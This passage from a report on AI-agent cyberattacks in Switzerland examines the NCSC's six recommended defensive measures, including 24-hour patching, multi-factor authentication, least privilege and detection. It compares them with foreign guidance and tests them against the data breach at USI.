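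Carrera described blackouts and tampering with wastewater systems as the worst case. An attacker who got far enough could cause such damage, but it goes well beyond anything reported in Switzerland. Carrera thought Swiss pragmatism was keeping the situation under control.

Foreign governments have also become more concerned. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. In November, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, raised its rating of the country's situation from "tense" to "tense to critical". But the BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) covers threats of every kind, so the new rating does not measure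 the danger from agents alone.

Schütz's forecast was milder than the NCSC's notice might suggest. According to Netzwoche, he does not expect an "Apokalypse" of attacks, but he said that attacks were becoming faster and more intense.

This seems about right for the near future. If agents kept breaking into critical infrastructure operators at the rate of three in two and a half weeks, they would add about 60 break-ins a year to the roughly 420 mandatory reports a year implied by the pace of January to August 2026. That would be a noticeable increase, but not a catastrophe. Three cases are a very poor basis for a forecast, though, and chance alone would allow anything from about 13 to 190 a year.

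## Would the recommended measures have stopped the attacks?

The NCSC's recommended measures would probably stop many attacks by AI agents, because agents mostly get in through weak passwords and known vulnerabilities. It is harder to tell whether the measures would have stopped the Swiss break-ins. USI is the only victim that has described how the intruders got in, and it has not said whether a fix existed for the flaw they used.

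### The six recommendations

In its notice of 24 November, the NCSC recommended six measures that companies should take "without delay". They are not legally binding.

| Measure | What it involves | What it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed systems | Taking systems off the internet, or admitting only certain countries or addresses | The search for targets |
| Fast updates | Installing critical security updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release | Entry through known vulnerabilities |
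| Multi-factor authentication or passkeys | Asking for a second proof of identity, or replacing the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device | Entry with guessed or stolen passwords |
| Least privilege | Giving each person and program only the access they need | Spread to other files and machines |
| Detection of unusual behaviour | Watching for odd logins, program activity and data volumes | Anything an intruder does after entry |
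| Regular penetration tests | Attacking one's own systems, or paying a specialist to do it | Weaknesses that the organisation has overlooked |

The NCSC wants multi-factor authentication or passkeys on every internal service accessible over the internet, such as webmail. This is strict but sensible, because an agent can try every account it finds, and one forgotten account may be enough to let it in. Strong passwords alone don't solve the problem, since criminals also use leaked ones. Netzwoche mentions a researcher who found an unprotected database of about two billion login details.

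Least privilege and detection matter once an intruder is inside. Suppose an agent guesses the password of someone at a small IT firm. If everyone at the firm is an administrator, the agent can use that password to reach the customers' data. If the account can open only that person's own projects, the agent needs a second weakness to reach the data, and its attempts to find one give the firm more chances to notice.

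### Schütz's argument about flaws

A headline on Constantin's article quotes Schütz as saying that AI agents "cannot get into a system" unless there is a flaw. If so, organisations need to reduce the number of flaws rather than adopt a new kind of defence.

His office had taken a similar position in May, when NCSC's *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) advised organisations to keep systems up to date, control access, train staff and review their security regularly. It called these well-established measures vital but set no deadline for updates. The November advice is mostly the same but more urgent. AFM's *Faster AI attacks call for greater resilience* (2026), from the Dutch financial regulator, also said that basic security measures remain as important as ever.

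Whether Schütz is right depends on what counts as a flaw. If the word covers every weak password, careless setting and undiscovered programming mistake, he is right almost by definition, but this doesn't help an organisation much, because it can't know all its flaws. He is sometimes wrong if it covers only problems the organisation could have fixed beforehand, because attackers also use flaws that have no fix. His argument works better as a description of current attacks, in which agents mostly get in the same way as human attackers, so closing those routes keeps out both.

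The December figures support him a little, since most of the attacks failed and the targets presumably had fairly ordinary defences. But the NCSC has not said what stopped the attacks, and some may have been harmless scans.

### Unknown flaws and attacks at night

Fast updates can't fix a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, but the other measures can still limit the damage. At the University of Ljubljana in August 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in one laboratory's mail server and encrypted part of a mailbox. According to the university's *Security incident affecting the local LECAD Zimbra email system*, the server ran separately from the faculty's central email, which the attack did not affect, and staff restored the data from backups. The university does not mention an AI agent, but separation would limit an agent in the same way.

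Attackers can also exploit a flaw after it is discovered but before the victim can install the fix, as Lee's test with Firefox showed. An organisation could meet the 24-hour deadline every time and still be vulnerable, since the 24 hours begin only when the update comes out.

Detection has a different weakness. Somebody has to react to the alert, and the internet provider that Microsoft studied had only minutes to do so. A large bank may have people watching its systems at night, but a village administration usually doesn't. It can pay an outside company to watch, or let software block suspicious accounts automatically, which will occasionally lock out an employee who is just working late.

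The AFM expects smaller organisations to have at least basic anomaly detection, a log of administrators' actions, and alerts for the most dangerous events. This is a more realistic goal for a firm with one IT employee than the NCSC's advice to detect "any deviations" from established behaviour, which would produce many false alarms.

Small firms may also lack a plan for responding to an alert, and an alert at night doesn't help if nobody has decided who may shut down the server. NCSC's *Hot topics* (2026), a list of the office's recent notices, summarises a study of small and medium-sized Swiss companies by the insurer Mobiliar. In the study, many companies were technically well protected but had gaps in their organisational preparedness.

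### Is 24 hours realistic?

The 24-hour rule covers only critical security updates for systems accessible over the internet, so it does not apply to an ordinary office computer behind a firewall.

The Swiss deadline is still short compared with those of other authorities. In 2025, Britain's Cyber Essentials certification scheme gave organisations 14 days to install critical and high-risk updates. Australia's Essential Eight guidelines allowed 48 hours for critical flaws in internet-facing services. The US agency CISA gave federal agencies one day to fix the Citrix Bleed 2 flaw in July 2025, but attackers were already exploiting it. The Swiss rule applies to every critical update, whether or not attackers are already exploiting the flaw. In June 2026, the AFM called for faster updates without setting a deadline.

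Most organisations are much slower than this. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of known exploited flaws in firewalls, VPN gateways and similar network-edge devices during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

Fixes have also been slow in Switzerland. In its report on the second half of 2025, BACS wrote that the ransomware Akira had spread partly through SonicWall devices, which companies use to protect their networks. SonicWall had published instructions for fixing a flaw from 2024, but some of the affected organisations had not followed them consistently and were therefore at least six months late.

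By a rough calculation, an organisation that has ten critical updates a year and takes 32 days to install each one has a publicly known hole for 320 days of the year, if the periods don't overlap. The 24-hour rule would cut that to at most ten days. Taking three days per update would cut it to at most 30, which is still most of the benefit, so the exact deadline matters less than treating these updates as urgent.

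Installing an update can take only minutes, but the organisation first has to learn about it, find every affected machine, make a backup and preferably test the update on a copy. Weekends also count towards the deadline. Microsoft normally publishes its monthly updates at about 7 p.m. Swiss time, so a firm without an evening shift cannot start until the next morning.

Finding the affected machines can be the hardest part. In October, the NCSC warned of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. It told operators to check web servers as well as applications and devices with PHP built in. The owner of such a device often can't update PHP separately and has to wait for the manufacturer. The November notice doesn't specify whether the 24 hours begin with the PHP update or the manufacturer's.

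Installing updates quickly also carries a risk. According to BACS, in two campaigns in September and November 2025, known as Shai-Hulud, attackers compromised more than a thousand packages of open-source code that developers build into their own programs. Anyone who automatically installs every new version of such a package may also install the attackers' code. This risk is a reason to check where an update comes from, but it doesn't justify leaving a critical flaw open for a month.

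The NCSC's advice to a wider audience was less strict. According to Netzwoche's summary of 2 December, the office recommended updating "regelmässig" (regularly) and using two-factor authentication where possible. It may have been addressing SRF's general audience, since few households can follow a 24-hour rule. Christophe Nicolas's opinion piece for the business association digitalswitzerland is closer to the stricter advice. He argues that planned update cycles no longer match the threat and that a company that only follows its patching schedule is already behind.

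### Systems that have to keep running

Many updates require a restart, which is a nuisance on an office server but a serious problem on a computer that controls pumps or monitors patients. Operators usually update such machines during planned maintenance, which may be months away. The manufacturer may also have to approve the update first, and an update that goes wrong could cause the outage the operator was trying to prevent. Operators with two machines for the same job can update them in turn, but a second machine costs money, and not every control system has one.

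The NCSC's notice makes no exception for these systems. Its most useful advice for them is its advice on exposed systems. The 24-hour rule covers only systems accessible from the internet, so it no longer applies to a pump controller once the operator takes it off the internet. If technicians need remote access, the operator can use an allow list, which admits only approved addresses. The AFM more explicitly calls for temporary protective measures where necessary and for isolating systems from one another.

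Isolating the controller prevents an agent scanning the internet from finding it directly, but an intruder may still get in through an office computer that is allowed to connect to the controller. The operator also has to install the update eventually.

Recent attacks on refrigeration controls show that operators don't always do this. On 10 November the NCSC reported that such attacks had reached Switzerland and that the recommended protection was not in place everywhere. *Refrigeration under cyber attack* (Climate Control News, 2026) quotes a CISA warning about controllers in grocery shops and cold stores that lack updates or are accessible over the internet. An attacker could change the temperature, spoil the stock or create a fire hazard. Neither agency reported that AI agents were involved, but a controller in this condition would be an easy target for one.

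An operator can only protect the devices it knows about, so the first measure listed in NCSC's *Measures to protect industrial control systems (ICSs)* (2020) is a database of devices.

### The measures applied to USI

USI could not easily hide its form system, because job applicants must be able to reach it from anywhere. Geo-blocking would have shut out applicants from abroad, and attackers can get around it by renting a server in Switzerland. The university could have restricted access to the pages where staff read the answers, if the software kept those pages separate from the public form. This would have helped only if the flaw was in the staff pages, and USI has not said where it was.

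Multi-factor authentication would probably not have helped, because a software flaw like the one at USI often lets an attacker bypass the login altogether.

Whether the 24-hour rule would have helped depends on when a fix came out, if one did. The first access was on 9 November and the last on 17 November.

| When a fix became available | What the 24-hour rule would have done |
|---|---|
| By 7 November | Closed the flaw before the first access |
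| From 8 to 15 November | Possibly come too late for the first access, but prevented the last |
| From 16 November | Probably made no difference |
| Never, because the flaw was new or in USI's own setup | Nothing |

Flaws in PHP and Java that the NCSC warned about that autumn illustrate the difference, though nothing connects them to USI. Updates for the PHP flaws were available on 21 October, 19 days before the first access, so a university that followed the rule would have been safe from them. The NCSC announced updates for Java4Shell, a critical Java flaw, on 18 November. No updating schedule would have stopped an intruder who used that flaw on 9 November.

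Least privilege, which means giving software only the rights it needs, might have reduced the harm even without a fix. A public form has to save new answers but doesn't need access to earlier ones. If USI had limited the public part to adding files, an intruder who took it over might have seen only new applications. The intruder evidently had access to all the files, so either the software had more rights than it needed or the flaw gave the intruder an administrator's rights. In the second case, tighter settings might not have helped.

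Opening every file at once creates the kind of unusual data volume that the NCSC wants organisations to detect, but USI's monitoring apparently didn't raise an alarm before the service failed. USI has not said on which day the intruders opened the files. An alarm would have been most useful if they looked around on 9 November and copied the files days later. If they copied everything on the first day, an alarm would probably have come too late unless it cut the connection automatically.

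A penetration test could have found the flaw if it was already public or lay in USI's own setup, provided the testers checked the form system and not just more prominent services. The paid test in the Swiss postal sector, which Inside IT reported, shows that outside researchers can find ways in. But a test in spring would have missed a flaw that an update introduced in summer.

The measure most likely to have helped USI, which is not among the six, was to regularly move completed forms to a server that was not accessible over the internet and delete those it no longer needed. The intruders would then have found less data, whatever flaw they used. USI has not disclosed how long it kept the forms, so it is unclear how many of the 8,000 people this would have protected.
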